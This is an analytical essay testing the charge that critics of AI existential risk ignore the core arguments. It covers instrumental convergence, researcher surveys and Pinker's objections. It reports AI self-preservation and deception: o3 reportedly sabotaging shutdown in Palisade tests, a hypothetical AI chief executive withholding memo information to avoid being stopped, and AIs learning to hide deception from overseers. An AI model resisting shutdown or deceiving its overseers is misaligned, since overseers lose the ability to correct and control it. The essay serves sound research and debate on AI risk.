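# The claim that critics of AI risk have not engaged with the core arguments

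## What the charge says and how it can be tested

Some researchers and writers, here called proponents, argue that advanced AI poses a serious risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human power over the future. Critics reject that conclusion or think the arguments for it fail. Proponents often charge that critics have not engaged with the core arguments. Here, engaging with an argument means stating it in a form its proponents accept and then giving a reason against one of its premises or steps. A critic can engage with an argument and still disagree with it.

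A typical example comes from LessWrong (LW), an online forum where many proponents write. A user had asked *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong* about AI. One commenter replied that the psychologist Steven Pinker and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson are intelligent but "clearly haven't engaged with the core arguments", because they say things like "just unplug it" and "why would it be evil?" The commenter also disagrees with the economist Robin Hanson, but credits him with having thought about the arguments at length. The commenter somewhat lowers their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe because intelligent people disagree.

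So the commenter was sorting critics and could have sorted some of them wrongly, which makes the charge testable, at least in this form. Testing it requires some knowledge of the core arguments.

### The core arguments

Most versions of the case rest on four premises.

One premise is that AI can far exceed human ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff are among the most pessimistic proponents, gives Go as an example in *The Problem*, its 2025 introduction to the subject. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and within three days played far better than any human. Critics who think machines will stall at the level of the best human scientists deny this premise, but pointing out that chatbots make silly mistakes does not challenge it unless the critic adds a reason why the mistakes will last.

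Ability does not bring good goals. This is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a machine of great intelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Someone who replies that a *truly* intelligent being would also be wise is using the word differently, and the sand-counter remains possible. The question "why would it be evil?" misses for a similar reason: the sand-counter bears nobody any ill will. (The thesis is also weaker than it can sound. Bostrom presents it as a claim about which minds are possible, which leaves open which ones people are likely to build.)

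Most goals give an agent reasons to seek power, an idea Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death. Saying that machines have no survival instinct is therefore no objection to this argument, since Bostrom grants that an artificial agent might place no value on its survival for its own sake.

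One premise of the argument is that it is hard to reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a July 2025 article by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an AI that learned to win a simple video-game race. During training, a shiny coin always lay along the route. When the researchers moved the coin off the shortest route, the AI kept veering towards it and sometimes lost. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin was in its usual place. A critic who argues that language models absorb human values from human text, and so tend to get the right goals, directly denies this premise.

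As Tarsney lays out the argument, building an agent of superhuman ability is dangerous if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power and developers cannot be very confident before release that training has removed the tendency. Orthogonality and the difficulty of instilling goals both support the second condition, since high intelligence will not remove the tendency by itself and developers will not reliably remove it. Tarsney defends only part of this argument. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, mainly because he does not know whether aligning AI (getting it to want what its makers want it to want) will be hard.

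Proponents also disagree about which premises matter most. MIRI's writers stress that an AI able to improve itself could set off a feedback loop and quickly surpass human ability. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), puts less emphasis than some others on self-improvement and very rapid escalation. Fenwick and Qureshi describe a catastrophe that requires no superintelligence, in which a huge number of copies of a roughly human-level system act together.

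Proponents also differ on the difficulty of instilling goals. In Russell's best-known example, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone alive tumours in order to run its trials. The machine pursues exactly the goal people gave it, but they chose the goal badly. MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near being able to give a superintelligence any chosen goal, good or bad, and expects training to produce some unrelated goal instead. A critic who refutes the cancer example has therefore answered Russell but barely addressed MIRI's argument. Anyone who accuses that critic of ignoring "the core arguments" should specify whose arguments they mean.

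### Three versions of the charge

"Hasn't engaged" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. The LessWrong commenter does not separate them, suggesting within a few lines that most intelligent critics have not thought about AI risk in depth, that they rebut garbled versions of the case, and that Pinker and Tyson miss its core.

One meaning of the charge is that the critic has not read the arguments. The evidence for this is what they cite, what they report having read, and whether they recognise the basic terms. The quality of their objection is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone can think of a good objection without reading the arguments, or make a bad one after reading them all.

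Choosing not to read the arguments can also be defensible. The question on LessWrong grew out of a comment by a user called 1a3orn, whom *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong* quotes at length. 1a3orn wrote that machine-learning engineers, looking from a distance, see a field with long-standing disagreements about basic matters and few predictions that set its theories apart from ordinary expectations. The field will carry on however well anyone criticises one part of it, so the engineers have "little reason to engage". 1a3orn admits the charge in its plainest form and offers an excuse. If the description of the field is accurate, this is a decent excuse for ignoring the arguments, but it gives no reason to think them false.

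A different complaint is that the critic attacks a straw man or a weak man. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguish the two in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). A straw man is a misstated version of the opponent's argument. For example, one person proposes amending a system of job interviews, and another replies that abandoning it would be absurd. A weak man is a real argument, accurately reported, that is among the worst available. In their example, an advocate of local food gives several independent reasons for it, and a critic refutes the one about saving fuel and dismisses the whole movement.

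An accuser can establish a straw man by comparing the critic's version of an argument with the original text. Establishing a weak man takes more work, because the accuser has to show that a better argument existed and that the critic treated refuting the bad one as settling the matter. Aikin and Casey see nothing wrong with refuting a weak argument in itself, since bad arguments have many adherents and somebody should refute them. They object to using the refutation to close the discussion or to portray the other side as not worth hearing.

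Scott Alexander, whose *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) popularized the idea among LessWrong's readers, worried that people who repeatedly see atheists refute creationism may come to feel that religion as a whole has been refuted. The same can happen to critics of AI risk. Some people do object that we could "just unplug it," but a proponent who answers only that objection and then concludes that the critics have no good arguments is also using a weak man. The LessWrong commenter avoided this by naming Hanson.

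The remaining version of the charge is that the critic has read the arguments and reports them fairly but misses the crucial step. This version is the hardest to check. Neither a reading list nor a comparison of texts can establish it, because the accuser must also explain which step is crucial, and proponents, as we have seen, give different answers. The charge can be fair, but it is also the easiest to abuse, since a proponent under pressure can always say that a different step is the crucial one. At the extreme, the charge becomes impossible to refute because every reply is counted as further evidence for it.

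### Four questions to ask of a critic

Four questions cover most of what separates an objection that engages from one that does not:

1. Can the critic state the argument so that its holders accept the statement?
2. Does the objection name a premise or step?
3. Would it matter if it were correct?
4. Does the critic answer the standard reply?

The "ideological Turing test" is a well-known, strict form of the demand for a fair statement of an opponent's view. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it on Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman, also an economist, had suggested that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer tries to pass for human. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five liberals who had social science doctorates. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on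 who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan added that the criterion is imperfect and that a fair test compares people in the same field. The idea has a following on LessWrong itself, where Multicore, in *Ideological Turing Tests*, calls passing a sign of deep understanding.

Engagement doesn't require a critic to pass for a believer, though. That test rewards acting, and it would penalise a critic who states the case correctly but in an unsympathetic voice. A debate format used at the Long Now Foundation, which a reader described in a comment on a later Econlib post (2011), comes closer to testing engagement. Each speaker had to restate the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction. Someone could still pass by reciting an argument without seeing why anyone believes it, which is one reason for the other three questions.

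The philosopher David Thorstad is one critic who names the step he disputes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. The first is that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power. Thorstad disputes that the second follows from the first, because agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one of them. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. It also would not be enough to show that many agents want some power, since most people want a salary but very few want to control the world. The argument for catastrophe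 requires that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not establish that.

Because the argument names its steps, even someone who rejects all of it can see what to dispute. This allowed Tarsney, responding to earlier work by Thorstad and others, to test one of them. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks whether an agent with such goals would more likely than not choose the option with more power. His answer is a qualified yes. In many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing what it wants, so the thesis predicts little there. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This supports the proponents in the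 scenario they care most about but weakens their case in ordinary ones.

Reviewers can do the same at shorter length. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives.

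How much an objection matters depends on whose argument it targets, and on which conclusion. Doubts about a sudden leap in AI ability matter a great deal to the case for AI risk in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which calls the issue "a huge crux", meaning a question whose answer would change the writer's mind. They matter less to Carlsmith. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that training gives an AI no reward for secret murder plots and so is unlikely to produce them. Fenwick and Qureshi point out that the pair still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%, and that people would want work done on a plane with a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing. If correct, the pair's objection would severely undermine the view that doom is nearly certain, but would do much less against the weaker claim that the problem deserves attention.

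Even careful critics have trouble with the standard reply. Thorstad objects to the cancer story on the grounds that language models show a good grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused, with sensible reasons. MIRI replies to this kind of evidence that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values. Fenwick and Qureshi give the example of a scholar of the American South before the Civil War, who may understand very well how slave owners justified themselves and feel no pull to agree. Since both sides expect a chatbot to give such answers, a few of them cannot settle the disagreement.

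The question needs a limit, or critics would have to keep answering new replies indefinitely. A reply is standard if proponents had published it and commonly gave it before the critic wrote, and a critic needs to answer it only once. If proponents later produce a new reply, the critic's earlier work still counts as engagement.

### The case of "just unplug it"

The slogan doesn't state the proponents' argument, so they have no summary to accept or reject. Read generously, it is an objection to the step from a power-seeking system to a disempowered humanity. On this reading, an AI might go wrong, but people would stop it. The objection would matter if it were true, because most of the catastrophic scenarios would end if people could always switch a dangerous system off in time.

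The slogan about switching off a dangerous AI does not address the standard reply, which is old and easy to find. MIRI's writers argue that a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, so a capable system would plan to avoid being shut down. Fenwick and Qureshi add that shutdown could be difficult in practice, since Google's services run on millions of servers in dozens of places, and computer viruses are hard to stamp out even though they can't plan. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 tried to sabotage attempts to shut it down, sometimes after explicit instructions to allow it. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists a similar question, about an AI "stuck inside a computer", among those the book answers.

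"Can't we just unplug it?" is still a serious question. Officials at the British Foreign Office asked it in earnest, according to *Un-unpluggability*, which praises their open-mindedness. *Un-unpluggability* mostly sets aside what an AI might want and looks at why systems of any kind are hard to turn off. They can move too fast, the danger can go unnoticed, or too many people can come to depend on them. It is also unclear who the "we" in the question would be, and how that group would agree to act. Proponents would like to be able to unplug a dangerous AI, but they doubt that there is a way to do it. Fenwick and Qureshi write that people should try to make powerful AI systems possible to unplug. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony available at openparliament.ca, that the world should build an "off-switch", by which he meant the technical,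 institutional and legal capacity to restrict the development of the most powerful systems. Joshua Keating's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) reports an analysis by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, of three possible ways to respond to an AI that has escaped control.

A better version of the objection would grant that the system has a reason to avoid shutdown but dispute that it would succeed. The system might lack the ability, and the reason need not outweigh everything else it values, as Thorstad's bank example suggests. On this view, weaker AIs will try and fail where people can see them before any AI can hide its intentions perfectly or copy itself beyond reach. Engineers will learn from those failures, and governments can use the time to build the off-switch. Hanson holds something close to the last part of this argument. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as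 saying that efforts to control AI ventures work best when they draw on experience with "concrete fielded systems". A comment in the discussion of that piece adds that the doomsday scenario needs several further assumptions, each unlikely at the outset.

This version states the proponents' view fairly, identifies the step it disputes, and has an answer to the point about motive. Among proponents, MIRI replies that the first AIs to attempt deception will do it badly, that observers will wrongly conclude the behaviour is harmless, and that training against it may only teach later systems to hide it better. The disagreement is now about whether failures will come early and visibly enough to serve as warnings and whether anyone will act on them, and evidence can bear on both questions.

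It would be a mistake to credit everyone who says "just unplug it" with the better version. Aikin and Casey call this an iron man: replacing a poor argument with a stronger one and attributing it to the original speaker, so that critics of the poor argument seem to have attacked a straw man. The LessWrong commenter was right about the slogan, but Pinker has written much more than that, and whether the commenter was right about him depends on the rest.

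## A 2025 survey of what AI researchers know about the arguments

Proponents make the same charge against people who build AI systems as they do against Pinker, a psychologist. A survey can check the plainest form of the charge, that critics have not read the arguments, by asking researchers what they know and what they believe and seeing whether the answers are related. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put such questions to 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Many of them did not know the terms proponents use, and those who knew least tended to worry least. Field suggests that doubts about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. The survey is decent evidence that many experts don't know the terms, but much weaker evidence that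 this explains the doubts.

### How the survey worked

Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% responded. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about 9% were safety researchers, mostly from that fellowship.

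Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four were ordinary machine-learning terms, running from "machine learning algorithms" to the more specialised "Markov random fields". The other four came from research on AI safety:

- The AI alignment problem is the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests.
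- Instrumental convergence is the premise about shared subgoals described earlier.
- Scalable oversight means methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than humans. Someone who can't tell whether a long computer program is safe, for example, can't reliably reward an AI for writing safe ones.
- Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had more time to reflect.

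Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed, and each group's average rating.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
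|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
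| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Next, each respondent received one of four short readings at random. Stuart Russell's explains why experts worry about alignment. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* warns mostly about technologies other than AI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor human extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again.

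### What the experts knew

Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, 77% for coherent extrapolated volition and 33% for the alignment problem.

Field understates experts' familiarity with instrumental convergence in the abstract, writing that only 21% "had heard of" it, and makes nearly the same mistake in the discussion. In the results section, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. At least 37% knew a little or more about it, and even more must have heard of it, because the 63% includes people who had heard the name but knew nothing else.

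Some of the terms are also more relevant to the charge than others. Only instrumental convergence and the alignment problem refer directly to parts of the core arguments, and two-thirds of respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem. Scalable oversight is a field of research on keeping control of AI. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal about what a safe AI should aim at, and someone can reject the case for AI risk without having heard of it.

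Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. The second result looks like good support for the LessWrong commenter, who took "just unplug it" as a sign that the speaker had not engaged with the arguments.

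### Why the gap does not explain the doubts

In the conclusion, Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of −0.23 is weak. A straight-line relationship between the two answers accounts for about 5% of the variation in either one (0.23 squared). With only around a hundred respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about −0.4.

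A few safety researchers may have produced much of the correlation. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one seventh (1.29 is nine divided by seven), so there were probably seven of them. They presumably knew the safety terms well, and they rated the claim that risks are overstated far lower than anyone else did. A small group like that can create a weak correlation even if familiarity makes little difference among the other respondents.

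The comparison on turning AIs off has the same problem. About 23% of respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and the 15% of that group who agreed were only three or four people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was 1.29. If all seven knew the term, somewhat more than 20% of the others who knew it agreed. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain in a larger sample.

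Because the survey measured knowledge and belief at the same time, it also can't show whether reading about instrumental convergence makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Few people join an AI safety fellowship without already being concerned about the subject. Someone who finds AI risk far-fetched has less reason to learn the vocabulary, as 1a3orn said of machine-learning engineers.

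People may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's control questions, 43% of these experts had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard of it. The phrase means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data, which is roughly what many of them do at work. Similarly, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AIs, although 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the standard term for the argument. Taken at face value, those percentages mean that at least one respondent in seven expected the drives while knowing at most the name of the argument. Some may have got the idea from films, and agreeing with a conclusion doesn't show that someone can reconstruct the reasoning for it. The survey didn't ask anyone to state an argument, so its results don't show who could.

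Among respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% still thought that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, compared with 41% of those less familiar. Some of that 29% may be informed critics whom the charge of non-engagement overlooks.

The readings are the part of the survey closest to an experiment. If unfamiliarity causes disbelief, explaining the arguments should reduce disbelief. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Respondents liked Russell's excerpt best, though even readings as different as Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article drew similar responses. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because just 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each text, and each reading took less than five minutes. A forecasting study discussed later in this report was a much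 harder test. Sceptics in that study spent weeks on the arguments and remained unpersuaded.

Some readers explained why they resisted the arguments. One complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph and ignored the possibility of a plateau. Another rejected the idea that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would have human-level intelligence. Both were objecting to a step in an argument. A third wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which is closer to a dismissal.

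A critic could also apply Field's reasoning to the most concerned respondents, who knew slightly less about standard machine learning than the others did. By that reasoning, worry about AI would come from not understanding how AI works, and many researchers believe this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a larger survey from 2023 in which about 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Proponents would be right to ask for more evidence than a small difference in vocabulary before accepting that explanation of their views.

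Field's results support a modest version of the charge, that many machine-learning researchers have not studied the safety literature. But the charge usually targets people who have publicly argued against AI risk, and Field sampled researchers in general. The sample is weak evidence even about researchers in general, since about nine in ten of those invited did not answer, and Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Informed critics may also choose not to take part in such surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to participate because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of "AI doomers", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

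### Larger surveys

That 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is a cruder measure than Field's, since people can think about the subject for years without coming across a particular argument, but the sample is 25 times as large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that participants who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, which fits Field's result.

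However, the respondents who had thought least about the subject were not dismissive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who led the survey, looks only at respondents who had given the subject "a little" or "very little" thought, meaning that it had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. If ignorance were the main source of disbelief, their estimate should have been clearly lower.

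The survey also gave some respondents a summary of Russell's version of the alignment problem, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. This suggests that many researchers accept that there is a problem without accepting that it deserves priority now, and "hasn't engaged" is a poor description of that position.

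Newer surveys add little about familiarity with the arguments. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 and found that only about 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. The survey did not measure knowledge of the arguments, and respondents who named another worry may have thought the arguments fail or taken them seriously but worried more about something else, such as misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues also warn against the habit among scientists and policymakers of blaming public mistrust of technology on ignorance, an explanation that social research has found to be flawed. The warning may also apply to proponents who blame AI researchers' doubts about the risk on ignorance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares,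 2026), a small survey that did measure familiarity, found no significant correlation between familiarity and people's risk estimates before the event.

### What researchers objected when they heard the arguments

Explaining the arguments to people and listening to their replies is a better way to find out whether ignorance explains disbelief. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, published conversations from a series of 97 interviews held that February and March, almost all with researchers who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Field's nine statements came from these interviews. Field had Claude, a language model, extract objections and counterarguments from 42 transcripts, and then reworded the top nine as statements to agree or disagree with. The researchers who raised these objections had just heard the arguments from the interviewer,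 which makes it harder to treat agreement with the statements as a sign of never having met the arguments.

The interviews focused on two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. To illustrate the incentive, the interviewer described an AI chief executive that must submit a one-page memo to get human approval for its plans. If people keep stopping its plans, the AI can do better by leaving information out of the memo, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

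Fifty-five of the 97 researchers called the argument about designers' intentions valid at least once, and 55 did the same for the argument about shutdown. These counts are generous, since they include people who also called the argument invalid. At least 15 people called the shutdown argument both valid and invalid in one conversation. About 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, and they were only slightly more likely than the others to accept the argument about designers' intentions. Thirty of the 55 who accepted it had never heard of alignment.

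The interviews seemed to affect people more than Field's readings did. Of 58 researchers who answered a question about changing their minds, 24 said they had changed their minds about something, although Gates, the interviewer, tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. Five or six months later, 42 of 82 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is evidence that some researchers had not properly considered the arguments before. They may not all have moved towards the proponents' view, since researchers who had rejected the argument about designers' intentions were more likely to report a lasting effect. Gates also mentions discovering "gaps in my models" through the conversations.

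Researchers who rejected the shutdown argument most often said that developers would not give the AI an objective that created such an incentive, or that people or other AIs would oversee it. Some responded to the argument about designers' intentions by saying that ordinary AI development would solve the problem, or that testing would catch failures before release. Others said that perfect alignment isn't necessary, or that humans have alignment problems too and society copes with them. Seventeen were more concerned about people misusing AI.

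Most of these objections pass part of the test for engagement set out earlier. They challenge the claim that reliable goals are hard to instil, or the claim that people would fail to notice and correct a bad one, and they would matter a great deal if they were right. They are weaker at answering the standard replies. Training can give an AI a goal its designers never chose, as in the video-game example described earlier, so a well-designed objective may not be enough. Human oversight may stop working once people can no longer judge what the system is doing, a problem that research on scalable oversight tries to solve. A researcher who has never encountered that reply has missed something important. But someone who thinks that good-enough alignment will do, because people will keep correcting the remaining faults, is making a claim about how much error can be tolerated, and learning more of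 the proponents' vocabulary would not settle it.

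## Steven Pinker's dispute with AI risk proponents, 2018 to 2026

Proponents who say that critics have not engaged usually mean public opponents, and surveys of researchers are a poor guide to those. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist whom the LessWrong commenter named, is a better test of their claim. He set out his doubts in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book about human progress, and was still defending them in November 2026. Several proponents answered him at length during those years, and he replied to some of them. His objections vary a good deal in quality. One attacks a view that proponents don't hold, but another disputes a premise they need, and he has defended that objection in several exchanges.

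### The lust for domination

*Enlightenment Now* discusses AI in a chapter on existential threats. Pinker adapted those passages for *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article subtitled "The robot uprising is a myth."

Pinker made his best-known objection before the book, in a short essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of attaining a goal, and said that the goal comes from elsewhere. Being smart, he wrote, "is not the same as wanting something". He argued that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped certain circuits in one species of primate, and that a machine has no such history. He found it telling that many "techno-prophets" never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone. Edge's *Fear our new robot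 overlords* (2016) quotes a similar passage, in which he accuses people who imagine AI catastrophes of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

Pinker's starting point is very close to the orthogonality thesis, because he too separates goals from intelligence. Proponents conclude that a highly intelligent machine need not care about people, while Pinker concludes that it need not want to rule them. Both conclusions follow, but they leave open whether a machine indifferent to people would seek power over them. Proponents answer that it would, on the basis of instrumental convergence. John Lawrence Aspden, commenting on a 2022 exchange between Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, agreed that there was no reason to expect a lust for domination. But he argued that a selfless altruist who wanted to end world poverty would find the job much easier as unchallengeable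 dictator of the world, even without caring about being dictator.

The domination objection does badly on the four questions. Proponents would not accept it as a statement of their argument. Pinker does name a specific step, from being intelligent to craving power, but the published argument doesn't include it. He is probably right that intelligence doesn't bring a craving for power, but that changes very little about the argument. He also doesn't answer the standard reply, which Bostrom had published three years before the Edge essay.

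In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker gave the "alpha-male lust for domination" as an example of the bad extrapolations that, in his view, muddle work on AI safety. His objection works against the resentful robots that sometimes appear in films and newspaper headlines, though they are a weak opponent. As a description of work on AI safety, it is a straw man. Aaronson answered in the comments that, to be dangerous, an AI would only need a vision of the world that differed from ours and the power to carry it out. Humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, he wrote, mostly because the animals were in the way or because nobody cared enough to protect them.

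LessWrong readers noticed the same sentence. In the discussion under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), an admirer of Pinker's books was "surprised and saddened" that he had argued about AI for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence or corrigibility (an AI's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off). Another reader suggested that Pinker might not have read about these ideas, and wondered which good introductions he could have found.

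That explanation is doubtful. A third commenter recalled Stuart Russell outlining both ideas to Pinker on a podcast, although Russell spent more of his time on his own approach to AI design. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, hosted the conversation, and about 40 minutes of it were about whether superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. If the commenter remembered correctly, Pinker had heard the argument and still described its supporters as worrying about something else, which is a different and worse fault than not having read it.

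Some LessWrong readers defended him. One asked whether instrumental convergence was core to AI in general or only to LessWrong's version of it, and observed that many AI researchers know little about such discussions. Field's survey later found this to be true, and a researcher can build excellent systems without the concept. But someone who sets out to rebut the case for AI risk has to address instrumental convergence, because the case relies on it.

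In the same 2022 exchange, Pinker wrote that an intelligent system pursues many goals, which trade off against one another. He used this point against the idea of machines with a single goal. He could have made a better objection by using it against instrumental convergence, as Thorstad does in his bank-robbery objection, which starts from almost the same observation.

### The paperclip machine

Pinker developed the single-goal objection during a dispute with Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk who then published as Phil Torres. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres accused Pinker of misrepresenting ideas, cherry-picking data, misquoting sources and ignoring contrary evidence. An article in Salon brought the accusations to a wider audience. Pinker replied in a letter to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who posted it on his blog as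 *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

Torres was right about Russell. Pinker had listed Russell among AI researchers who dismiss the existential threat, although Russell worries about badly designed AI. Pinker replied that Russell, in the same article, says there are reasons for optimism and lists five ways people will manage the risks. But someone who thinks a danger needs managing has not dismissed it. Pinker also wrote that most AI researchers dismiss the threat. Whatever researchers thought in 2019, that claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 survey described earlier, in which the median estimate was 5%.

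The other disputed sources matter less to the argument about AI. Pinker quoted the writer Eric Zencey on how seductive apocalyptic thinking is. Zencey does think that an apocalypse may be coming, and told Pinker that being seductive "doesn't make it wrong". Pinker answered that he had borrowed an apt phrase without claiming Zencey as an ally. Readers could still get the wrong impression, but the passage doesn't misstate any proponent's case about AI. (Torres also caught Pinker misnaming the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Pinker corrected it in the next printing.)

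Pinker complained in turn that the Salon article did not answer the arguments in his chapter and only appealed to the authority of people Torres agreed with. He has a point about the complaints over quotations, since a book can misquote Zencey and still be right about AI. But he also suggested that Torres was attacking the book to protect a career built on warning about AI, which is a guess about motive and has no bearing on whether Russell belonged on the list.

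In the letter, Pinker argued mainly against the paperclip maximiser scenario, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. He accused Russell and others of imagining an outlandish technology with no safeguards and then announcing that we need safeguards. Engineers already know this, he wrote, and even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. He argued that nobody would build a machine to pursue one goal regardless of all other consequences, and that such a machine would not be intelligent if somebody did.

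This objection is stronger than the one about domination. Pinker describes the thought experiment accurately and names the premise he rejects, that developers would release a powerful system with a badly chosen goal. His remark that such a machine would not be intelligent is weaker. He defines intelligence as skill at attaining goals that come from outside it, so a machine that was brilliant at making paperclips would be intelligent by his own definition.

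Pinker's objection is stronger against Russell than against MIRI. If engineers reliably avoid choosing bad goals, Russell's cancer example becomes much less persuasive, but MIRI's worry about training still applies.

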